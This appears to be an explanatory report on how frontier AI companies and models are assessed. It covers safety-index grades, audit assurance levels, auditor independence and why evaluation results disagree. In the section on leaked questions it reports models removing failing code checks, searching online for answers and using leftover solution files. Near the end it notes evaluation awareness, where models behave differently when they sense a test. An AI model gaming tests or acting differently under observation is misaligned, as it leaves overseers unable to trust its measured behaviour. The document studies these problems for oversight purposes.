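| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | 0.33 |

Letter grades can make a small change look important. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C between the last two editions because its score fell by 0.03, although one passage in the 2026 edition still gives it a C+. The latest edition also changed the method slightly by adding a panel member and two indicators, on incidents and military use.

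Meta's rise and xAI's fall are larger. Meta published a new framework in April 2026, and its grade for safety frameworks rose from D+ to C-. xAI skipped the survey for the first time since the first edition, and its grade for information sharing, which depends partly on whether a company answers the survey, fell from C to D. Part of xAI's decline may therefore be due to skipping the survey, but it also failed on current harms in both editions.

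A company's grade can rise even when some reviewers object to its changes. In 2026 one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its earlier commitments had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- in that edition, and the panel judged the framework the most detailed of the five that the graded companies had published. Because the grade is an average, it doesn't show how much reviewers disagreed about how far a dropped commitment should lower a company's grade.

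### Why the graders disagree about Google DeepMind

SaferAI and the institute both grade Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The fairest comparison uses the institute's winter 2025 grades, because they date from about the same time as SaferAI's scores.

| Company | SaferAI, overall | Institute, safety frameworks only | Institute, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | C+ |
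| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

Stelling and colleagues noticed that other graders put Google DeepMind well above Meta. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues say the graders differ because SaferAI scores only the frameworks, while the others also count safety research and reports on individual models. That helps explain the overall grades, but not why the institute's panel gave Google DeepMind's framework the same C+ as those of Anthropic and OpenAI in a domain built on SaferAI's criteria.

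The weights SaferAI gives its four groups could explain why Google DeepMind ranks below Meta. Google DeepMind scored higher than Meta only in risk treatment, but it would lead by 21.8% to 21.0% if that group counted for 40% of the total and the others for 20% each. No weighting could bring Google DeepMind level with OpenAI, which scored higher in all four groups.

The rest of the difference must come from within the groups, or from the evidence and the raters' judgement. In 2026 the institute's reviewers praised Google DeepMind for matching its capability thresholds to security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. SaferAI also gave it good marks for this, but those criteria are a small part of the total, and SaferAI took marks off for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A reviewer who cared most about security could reasonably have given a higher grade. The institute's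 reviewers could also use survey answers, which SaferAI's method excludes. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much each cause contributed or how closely the seven reviewers agreed.

Agreement between the two graders is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Future of Life Institute draws on SaferAI's work. The institute noted in its newsletter that SaferAI's 2025 ratings resembled its own, with Anthropic first and OpenAI second. But its evidence sheet from that summer included percentage scores on SaferAI's criteria. In 2026 it again used SaferAI's indicators and evidence, though its own panel did the scoring.

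### Grading from public documents

A company can lose marks by changing its wording without changing what it does. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that would review its plans for a dangerous model. The September 2025 version mentioned only an "appropriate governance function", and SaferAI lowered its score. The councils may still do the same work, but the new wording makes it harder for an outsider to know who is responsible, so the lower score is fair as a judgement of the document.

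Companies can also gain marks for promises they don't keep. In its framework, xAI committed to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without the usual model report. SaferAI scored commitments on the assumption that companies would keep them. It also scored whether a framework included a practice without judging the quality of that practice. A company could set a capability threshold too high to catch a dangerous model and still do well on that criterion.

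Security is especially hard to grade because companies have good reasons to keep the details secret. Amazon got SaferAI's highest score for security measures, 74%, after publishing nearly three pages of details such as its encryption standards. Naver and xAI gave no details and scored 0. This approach can understate the security of a company that keeps its measures private. The institute doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose this, so its grade leaves out an important safeguard.

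The reviewers also had to decide how to grade companies that disclosed little. When companies had published little about whistleblowing, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation. None of the three Chinese companies has published its own framework, but reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly better grades than DeepSeek because those two companies have dedicated safety teams. Chinese companies may also put more effort into meeting government standards than into publishing voluntary promises, which could bias the grades against them. The institute gives its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules to reduce this bias.

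The index allows two rough checks on how much openness alone affects the rankings. The first is to average the five letter grades other than information sharing, the domain that rewards openness most directly. The top four companies stay in the same order. The second is to look only at current harms, where much of the evidence comes from outside benchmarks and news reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still lead, but Meta falls behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The lead of the top three therefore doesn't come only from publishing a lot, but the order below them depends heavily on which evidence is counted.

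### How companies and graders respond

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered the institute's 2026 survey. Their answers fill some gaps in the public record, but the institute can't verify them and has to assume that official statements are true.

Stelling and colleagues partly accept the developers' case for flexibility. They think flexible wording may suit a document that helps a company learn, but it gives regulators and the public little to hold the company to. They also praise Anthropic for publicly explaining why it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, which other companies had not done when they weakened their own commitments.

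Firm promises also carry a legal risk, since California can fine large developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks. A company's lawyers may therefore most want to remove the wording that earns the most marks from SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues reply that this legal risk is the accountability a framework should provide.

In their first round, in 2024, the graders counted all public documents. They give three reasons for later grading only the frameworks. A framework is a lasting commitment, while a research paper may describe something the company did once. Large companies also publish far more than small ones, and reports on individual models vary too much to score consistently.

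The Future of Life Institute wants its grades to influence companies. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said of the first edition that "the purpose of this is not to shame anybody", according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. But the institute describes the index as a way to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Some of those standards are contested policy positions. For example, one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

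### Outside grades and maturity ratings

SaferAI and the institute don't have inside access to developers, so they often can't tell whether a developer lacks a practice or just hasn't published it. An assessor with inside access, as in CNITSEC's scheme for AI-security firms, can also check whether staff follow the written policy.

Suppose one developer promises to test its models every three months but skips half of the tests, while another tests every month but publishes nothing about it. SaferAI would score the first developer higher on testing frequency. An assessor with both companies' test logs would score the second higher.

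Outside graders can grade companies that would never invite an assessor, and they can apply the same criteria to every company. A company also can't steer them towards its best-run project, as some software contractors did with government evaluators.

Neither kind of rating measures how safe a particular model is. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) makes this point to business customers, who might otherwise mistake a C+ for a certification of the product they are buying.

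## How much confidence does an assessment deserve?

Two assessments can reach similar verdicts on very different evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk of its models automating research and development to be very low. According to METR, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees, because the models had already maxed out most of the relevant tests. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. By then METR's staff had read a private version of the risk report and much other internal data, and they thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. The second verdict deserves more confidence than the first, but a reader can't tell that from the words "low" and "very low". A verdict therefore needs a second rating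 for how the assessor reached it.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rating, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Fortune (2026) reported that the paper came out alongside the launch of AVERI, a non-profit that a former OpenAI policy chief set up to promote independent audits. Some co-authors work for organisations that test frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical obstacles well, but their employers could also gain from more auditing.

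Even a high AAL can come with bad news, since an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Access to systems | Access to documents and staff | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off | Some documents about that system, written statements from the company, interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
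| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside the key systems, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use | Full safety arguments, decision records, past incidents, interviews across several departments | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | A complete view inside all models, training data, continuous monitoring | Any process, decision or relevant member of staff, including internal messages about safety | Several million dollars a year |
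| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure, with inspection of models and chips | Full access for several separate teams, with short-notice inspections and interviews | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. They might conclude that in three weeks they found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They could miss an ability that takes skill to elicit, and they learn little about the company's other systems.

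AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, check that the model they examined is the one customers get, and compare written policies with what staff do. They can then conclude that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

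An AAL-3 assessment covers the whole company. Auditors could conclude, for example, that the company has done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. They would catch most concealment, but Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on this level when the stakes are very high.

AAL-4 is meant to let auditors confirm compliance even if a well-funded company tried hard to cheat. It adds cryptographic records, checks on the chips, unannounced inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. It could be used to verify an AI safety agreement between the US and China. A company could still evade the checks with a completely new method.

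In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought AAL-3 would be very difficult and AAL-4 was infeasible, because both need technology that doesn't yet exist in usable form, such as reliable ways to prove from computing records that a company has no hidden training runs. They thought large investments might make AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

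### One claim at two levels

Larchfield, the invented developer with good procedures and weak filters, claims that its safeguards stop its AI from helping with biological weapons. Suppose AAL-1 auditors spend three weeks sending 300 different attack messages to its main product, and every attack fails. By the same calculation as for 300 years without a catastrophe, the auditors can be about 95% confident that the true success rate of such attacks is below 1%. But this result applies only to attacks like the ones they tried, and a rate just under 1% would still produce nearly 100 successes in 10,000 attempts.

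The auditors could also assess the product correctly but misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and the first four problems below are examples.

| Problem at Larchfield | Auditors at AAL-1 | Auditors at AAL-3 |
|---|---|---|
| A version for research partners has no filters | Probably miss it, because they examine one system | Find it, because every model is in scope |
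| Engineers loosen a filter a month after the audit | Miss it, because they have left | Find it through continuous monitoring |
| A patient user gets help by spreading a request over many innocent-looking chats | May miss it | Have a much better chance, with more time and full logs |
| Hackers can steal the model and run it without filters | Probably miss it | Probably find it, because they also examine security |
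| An attack method exists that no expert has thought of | Miss it | May also miss it |
| Staff tamper with the auditors' monitoring tools | Have no such tools | May miss it |

The AAL-3 auditors could report that the safeguards were running on every version all year and that no known method reliably got past them. That is much stronger evidence than a record of 300 failed attacks, but it doesn't prove that the safeguards will stop the next attack.

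### What other assessors can see

An internal audit department checks a company's own controls and reports to the board, so the managers it checks don't control its findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a frontier developer's audit department could examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring) and how the company makes decisions. Findings about models go out of date fastest. With a major release roughly every 110 days, a developer that audited its models once a year could release three between audits.

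Larchfield's internal auditors could read the incident log and ask the engineers why they loosened the filter, which few outsiders get to do. But Larchfield pays the auditors' salaries, and its board can keep their report private. Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists, which also lets the company keep its most sensitive information among its own staff.

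Developers also hire outside testers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes three jobs that these testers do:

- Confirmation: they check the developer's own work. They might repeat its tests, or ask whether a biology quiz measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge of microbes.
- Robustness: they use their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards.
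- Supplementation: they lend the developer expertise it lacks, for example by designing a biosecurity test for its staff to use.

Only the first two check a safety claim. When a developer announces that it worked with outside experts, readers should find out which job the experts did. Even confirmation can miss problems. An expert who reviews a test's design won't notice that somebody ran it incorrectly, and one who reviews documents sees how the safeguards should work but not how they perform under attack. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers also often get limited access and little information or time.

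Government institutes can bring knowledge that private testers lack. Anthropic says the British and American institutes have deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. When assessing Larchfield's claim, they might know which steps in making a weapon real groups find hardest. But their testing can depend on the developer's consent. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the UK's AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

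Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with new models. They would rather have private auditors do the work while governments set the rules and punish negligence. This would also keep any one institution from having too much power over AI oversight.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has satisfied an outside certification body that its AI management system meets the standard's requirements. The system consists of the policies, responsibilities and procedures the company uses to run its AI work. Auditors look for an AI policy, a process for assessing risks and effects on people, regular internal audits, and a way to correct problems. They also check records and interview staff to see whether the company follows its procedures. The certificate applies only to the scope written on it,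 which may be a single product or department.

The standard doesn't require auditors to test a model for dangerous capabilities or to attack its filters. It also sets no limit on how often a safeguard may fail, and it lets the company choose its own criteria for acceptable risk. Larchfield could therefore get a certificate with its weak filters in place, as long as it had assessed the risk, recorded its decisions and followed its own plan. The certificate would be good evidence that Larchfield manages its AI work in an orderly way, but it would add almost no support to Larchfield's claim about biological weapons.

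A certificate or other favourable report can look better than it is if its scope is narrow. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for an endorsement of the whole system. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she benefits from demand for thorough work, but the warning is sound, and buyers should check a report's scope before relying on its conclusions.

### Access against security

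METR's recent work at Anthropic is an example of assessment with deep access. METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for the team. The work was closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 in duration and access, but it was narrower than a full audit because it focused mainly on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

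METR's access to Anthropic's private report made a difference. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, where it called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. Using figures available only in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

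Readers still had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published its main conclusions freely and listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. An auditor can therefore be highly confident for reasons that readers can't check.

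Developers have good reasons to be cautious about sharing information. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other AI developers, and that publishing this information could increase the risk. Auditors might also leak a model or carry one client's secrets to another. The Frontier Model Forum would give assessors only the minimum information they need. But assessors often can't know what they need until they have started looking, and a developer that decides for them can steer them away from a problem, even by accident.

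Technical and legal controls can ease this conflict. Auditors can work on the company's premises with monitored laptops, and access to secrets can be divided among team members. Brundage and colleagues also describe secure computing environments that hide the auditor's tests from the developer and the developer's model from the auditor. In the trials they cite, researchers had tested these environments only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

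### Independence against expertise

Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them, and many still own shares in those companies. Barring them all from auditing might leave too few qualified auditors, but an auditor with shares has a reason to be lenient with the company. Brundage and colleagues suggest a compromise in which lead auditors would own no shares in the company they audit, other team members would have to disclose theirs, and recent employees could do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction.

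Financial independence is harder to achieve. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than about 10% or 15% of its fees. There are few frontier developers, and an auditor paid equally by six of them, with no other clients, would get about 17% of its fees from each. A large professional services firm can stay under the limit more easily, but it may have less expertise in frontier models or want to sell the same developer other services.

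Anthropic uses both paid and unpaid evaluators. It pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic has also said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

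METR takes no fee from Anthropic and no donations from AI companies or their employees, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic can't veto METR's publications, but critics still see possible conflicts of interest. METR is less dependent on Anthropic than a paid firm would be, but it still needs Anthropic's goodwill to get access for the next assessment.

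### Shopping for a lenient auditor

A company that chooses its own auditor can look for one that is likely to approve. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of giving a weak developer a favourable report, and the auditors err independently. If the developer secretly hires five and publishes only the best result, its chance of getting at least one favourable report rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), even if every auditor is honest. Paying the same fee whatever the result helps a little, but an auditor may still hope for another contract.

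There is a case for letting developers choose their own assessors. Testing methods vary in quality, few assessors are experts in both AI and biology, and a developer may know best who can test a particular model. A fixed list of approved auditors could also keep weak methods in use and exclude newcomers with better ones.

Brundage and colleagues would keep a wide choice of auditors but make that choice harder to exploit. They propose standard contract terms, public disclosure of financial ties, and an oversight body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The model for this body is the board that the US created to oversee company auditors after the Enron accounting scandal. They also want research into ways to pay auditors without relying on the companies being audited.

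*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies that signed a White House accord have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, which makes these questions urgent. According to Desai, the accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could therefore claim to have kept its promise whether it hired a team for a year with full access or bought a two-week review from a firm that helped design its safeguards.

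## Why do two tests of the same model disagree?

Two tests of the same model often disagree because the testers used different prompts, tools or numbers of attempts, marked the answers differently, or asked too few questions to get a stable score. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in just over half of cases. For 98% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score, so most results could not be checked this way.

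Two tests of the same model can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. One might measure what the model can do for a determined attacker, and the other how well it serves an ordinary customer.

### Prompts, tools and settings

Scores depend heavily on how much effort testers put into elicitation, or drawing out a model's abilities, and even the layout of a question can matter. Apollo Research's *We need a Science of Evals* cites format changes that moved scores by about 5 percentage points, and one study in which they moved scores by up to 76 points. Those results come from older models, but a tester who tries only one prompt can still miss an ability the model has.

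A tester can also overdo elicitation by adjusting the prompt until the model does well on a set of questions, then reporting the score on those same questions. Part of that score reflects how well the prompt fits the questions. *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The Network, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, recommends dividing the questions into three sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

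Using 70 to 80 percent of a 100-question benchmark for tuning leaves 20 to 30 questions for the final score, so the result is fairer but much less certain. The Network treats these percentages as a rule of thumb, and a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning.

Companies also change their testing tools and settings from one release to the next. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* traces how three companies ran SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Its author also wrote OpenAI's explanation of why the test no longer meaningfully measured programming ability.

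| Model | How the company ran the test |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 tasks, with a command line, a file editor and a planning tool |
| Claude 4 | All 500 tasks, without the planning tool and with reasoning switched off |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Apparently the same setup as Claude 4, average of 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reasoning switched on, average of 25 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Maximum reasoning effort, average of 5 runs |
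| OpenAI's o3-mini | 477 tasks, average of 4 runs |
| Gemini 3 | Apparently all 500 tasks, with a command line, a file tool and a submit tool, average of 10 runs |

The missing tasks alone can change a score by several points. A model that solves 400 of the 500 tasks scores 80% on the full set. On OpenAI's 477 tasks, it would score 79% if it could solve all 23 missing tasks and 84% if it could solve none of them. Averaging 25 runs instead of 5 matters less here, because it makes a score steadier without raising it.

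Some of these changes have mundane causes. According to the post, the weeks before a launch are chaotic. If a company plans ten runs and technical faults spoil three, it may report an average of five runs instead of delaying the release.

Two testers who choose identical settings can still get different results. A model's output varies a little even with its randomness set to zero, partly because providers process requests in batches. A provider may also run a compressed version of the model or limit it to shorter inputs than other providers do. To catch such problems, the Network advises testers to compare early results with published scores and investigate large gaps. But a tester who looks for faults only when a result differs from the developer's will tend to end up with results that match the developer's.

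### How many attempts count

Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of single attempts, and its developer requires stronger safeguards at 20%. Whether the model crosses that threshold depends on how the tester counts successes.

| What the tester reports | Score | Reaches 20%? |
|---|---|---|
| Average success per attempt | 5% | No |
| At least one success in 4 attempts | 19% | No |
| At least one success in 5 attempts | 23% | Yes |
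| At least one success in 10 attempts | 40% | Yes |
| At least one success in 50 attempts | 92% | Yes |
| Success in more than half of 10 attempts | Almost 0% | No |

Evaluators call the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts "pass@*k*". If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, pass@*k* is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or about 0.40 for ten attempts. This formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model fails because it lacks a piece of knowledge, it may fail every attempt.

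A model's average score across many tasks doesn't show how many it would solve with more attempts. A model that averages 5% on 100 tasks might have a 5% chance of solving each one. Or it might solve the same five every time and never solve the other 95, in which case its score would still be 5% after fifty attempts. Only task-by-task results can distinguish these two cases.

The right way to count depends on who would use the model. An attacker can often try again until something works, so pass@*k* is a better guide to misuse. A business that acts on the model's first answer needs the average. The Canadian government's AI safety institute draws a similar distinction in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, between a single trial and repeated attempts by a user who asks for the same thing in hundreds of ways. It wants testers to report which situation they had in mind.

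OpenAI has changed how it tests its models on AIME, a mathematics competition. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, the company scored o1 on its most common answer from 64 attempts, and o3 on its most common answer from 8. By GPT-5, it had apparently dropped the voting and given the model tools. OpenAI warned in a footnote against comparing results with and without tools, but a reader who sees only the headline scores would miss the warning.

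### Too few questions

A score of 20% on 100 questions has a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 28%. The standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) = 0.04, and the interval extends about two standard errors on either side. If two laboratories each draw 100 questions at random from the same large pool, their scores for the same model could easily differ by up to 11 percentage points by chance.

Sampling error matters most near a threshold. If the threshold is 20% and the model's true success rate is exactly 20%, each laboratory has a roughly even chance of finding that the model reaches it, so the two will disagree about half the time. Each would need about 1,500 questions to narrow the 95% confidence interval to 18–22%. With only 25 questions, about what remains of a set of 100 after the Network's three-way split, the interval runs from 4% to 36%.

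Repeating a test with the same questions averages out variation in the model's answers, but it can't correct for an unusually easy set of questions.

ISED gives an example in which one model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 87. The first score has an interval of 74% to 89%, so the second model may be no better. If both models answered the same questions, comparing their answers question by question tells the tester more, because part of the luck in choosing the questions cancels out.

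More sophisticated statistics can extract more information from the same test. NIST's AI 800-3 recommends generalised linear mixed models, which estimate both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. NIST tried the method on 22 models and three benchmarks to estimate how the models would do on similar questions. The method measured the uncertainty more efficiently than existing methods that don't use regression. It also separated the sources of variation, so a tester can see whether more questions or more runs would help.

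### Scoring rules and AI judges

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but many safety tests produce long answers that another AI model has to judge. Different judges can give the same answers different scores. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests whether chatbots behave like clingy companions, for instance by faking feelings. Six people labelled 180 responses, with two labelling each one, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of three AI judges.

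| Who judged | Agreement with a human label | Agreement corrected for chance (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| A second person | 86.7% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.4% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 0.44 |

When a problem is rare, errors of this size can produce more false alarms than real cases. If a model breaks a rule in 10% of its responses, a judge that misclassifies 18% of the responses that break the rule and 18% of those that don't will report a rate of 0.10 × 0.82 + 0.90 × 0.18 ≈ 24%. A judge with a 28% error rate will report 32%. Two laboratories using these judges would disagree by 8 points, and both would report more than twice the true rate.

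A judge may also favour models from its own company. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), a newsletter by evaluation researchers, points out that a Claude model supplied the violation labels in the main study and that Claude models ranked first in four of the nine categories. Those rankings could reflect better behaviour or a lenient judge. The researchers also re-scored responses with the other two judges, which is a sensible check.

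The Network recommends checking any AI judge's decisions against human decisions on a representative sample, and suggests using several judges or marking guides. People also disagreed with each other on 13% of the *EUDAIMONIA* responses, so some of the disagreement comes from the rules. A clearer definition of "faking feelings" might reduce disagreement more than a better judge would.

### Different languages

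A model's safeguards may work in English and fail in another language, so an institute that tests in English and one that tests in Swahili could reach opposite conclusions and both be right. But poor translations, or a judge that reads Swahili badly, could produce the same disagreement. The institutes would have to rule those out before attributing the disagreement to the model's safeguards.

The Network has run a joint testing exercise on this problem. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes it in *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. They examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, and tried to make the testing more consistent. One advantage of a joint test over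 separate national tests is that participants can agree on the models, questions and marking in advance.

### Leaked questions

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models. Suppose a model that would normally solve 20% of a 100-question benchmark has memorised 15 of the answers. It gets those 15 right plus 20% of the other 85, for a score of 32%. A laboratory that tests the same model on new, equally hard questions would still measure 20%.

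ISED recommends keeping some of the questions private and comparing scores on the private and public questions. How many to keep private is still debated. Developers can use the public questions to generate similar ones for training, so a small private set may not be enough. NIST has started a testing programme that withholds all its test data from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Participation is voluntary, and NIST warns against reading too much into early results because the programme starts with few datasets and tasks.

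When test questions are kept private, outsiders can't check them for errors or repeat the test. Secrecy also doesn't stop other forms of cheating. The Network lists cases of models searching for answers online, removing checks that their code is failing, or finding solution files left in the test environment. A laboratory that cuts off internet access may therefore measure a lower score for the same model than one that doesn't.

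### A model or a whole system

Customers usually use an AI model as part of a system that may add instructions, tools, filters and monitoring. A test with the filters switched off measures what the model can do, including its dangerous capabilities, while a test of the finished product measures what a user can get from it. The first might produce expert-level help with a pathogen, and the second only refusals.

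Neither result can replace the other, because the test without filters matters if someone steals the model, while the test of the product better measures the risk from ordinary users. The Network asks testers to document whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice.

Models can also behave differently when cues in the input suggest they are being tested. The Network warns that a model may have this evaluation awareness even if it never mentions it.

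### What governments have agreed

The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and has since refocused on the science of evaluation. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025. On 13 February 2026, as NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) announced, they published their areas of agreement and some open questions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points on which members agree. Evaluators should:

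1. Decide what an evaluation is for before they design it.
2. Explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. Choose whether to measure best-case or everyday performance, and set up the test accordingly.
4. Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts, even on a small budget.
5. Report each evaluation separately, including the elicitation it involved.
6. Make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
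7. Support the validity of the results with estimates of uncertainty and realistic test conditions.
8. Consider how performance and safeguards vary between languages and cultures.

These points are sensible but general, and they don't set a number of attempts or a minimum number of questions. Two institutes could follow all eight, and one could still report 5% and the other 40% for the hacking task above, as long as each explained its method.

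Five questions remained open:

- Does every evaluation need a risk model, an account of how the thing it measures could lead to harm?
- What should evaluators do first when money, staff and time are short?
- Which details should they publish, and which should they withhold?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should evaluators test whole AI systems?

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes answers that members have since proposed to three of these. France's institute would start with the decision that depends on the result, run light tests, and run deeper tests only if the light ones find something. Singapore's wants to use realistic test environments and to measure how a system reached an outcome as well as the outcome itself. Canada's would publish as much as possible but withhold dangerous datasets, methods for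 getting around safeguards, and some test questions.

Canada suggests sharing sensitive test details with trusted bodies, such as other members of the Network. Under this approach, the most dangerous tests are the hardest for outsiders to repeat. Governments could investigate a disagreement over a bioweapons test, but the public would have to trust their explanation.

### The best-practice document

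The most useful idea in the Network's *Best Practice* document, completed in July 2026, is to separate how a model produces its answers from how the tester scores them. Testers should always use the same criteria, marking guide and grader for every model so that the scoring is comparable. The conditions for producing answers depend on the purpose of the test. A tester gives two models the same prompt to see how each responds to it, but may need a different prompt for each to see what it can do at its best.

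Suppose Model A scores 30% and Model B 40% with a shared prompt, but A reaches 45% and B only 42% with prompts written for each model. B is better for a customer who will use the shared prompt, but A has greater potential. The second comparison is fair only if the tester worked about equally hard on both models. The Network tells testers to record each change they made and its effect, but doesn't specify how much effort is enough.

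The guidance covers only existing automated tests, mostly of capability. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026), it leaves out tests of AI agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and human uplift studies, which measure how much more people can do with AI than without it. These are some of the most relevant tests for severe risks. The Network plans to work on agents next.

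The document builds on AI 800-2, a draft from NIST in the US. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026 and asked for comments until 31 March. The draft contains voluntary practices for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. They are mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI. NIST had apparently not published a final version by early December.

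Princeton University's *NIST benchmark reliability* argues that accuracy is necessary but insufficient, and that evaluators should treat reliability as an objective in its own right. A model that scores 80% on average might get the same questions right every time or different ones on each run, and the average doesn't show which.

NIST has also begun to fill one of the gaps in the Network's guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) introduced a draft on uplift studies on 24 November, with comments due by 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.)

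Outside government, the group Evals-Consensus ran a Delphi survey, in which experts answer questions in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. According to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest*, the group then published guidance on how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations. Individuals and organisations from several sectors signed a statement of support. Signing is easier than changing how a company tests its models, so the statement is better evidence that the signatories support the guidance than that they test models the same way.

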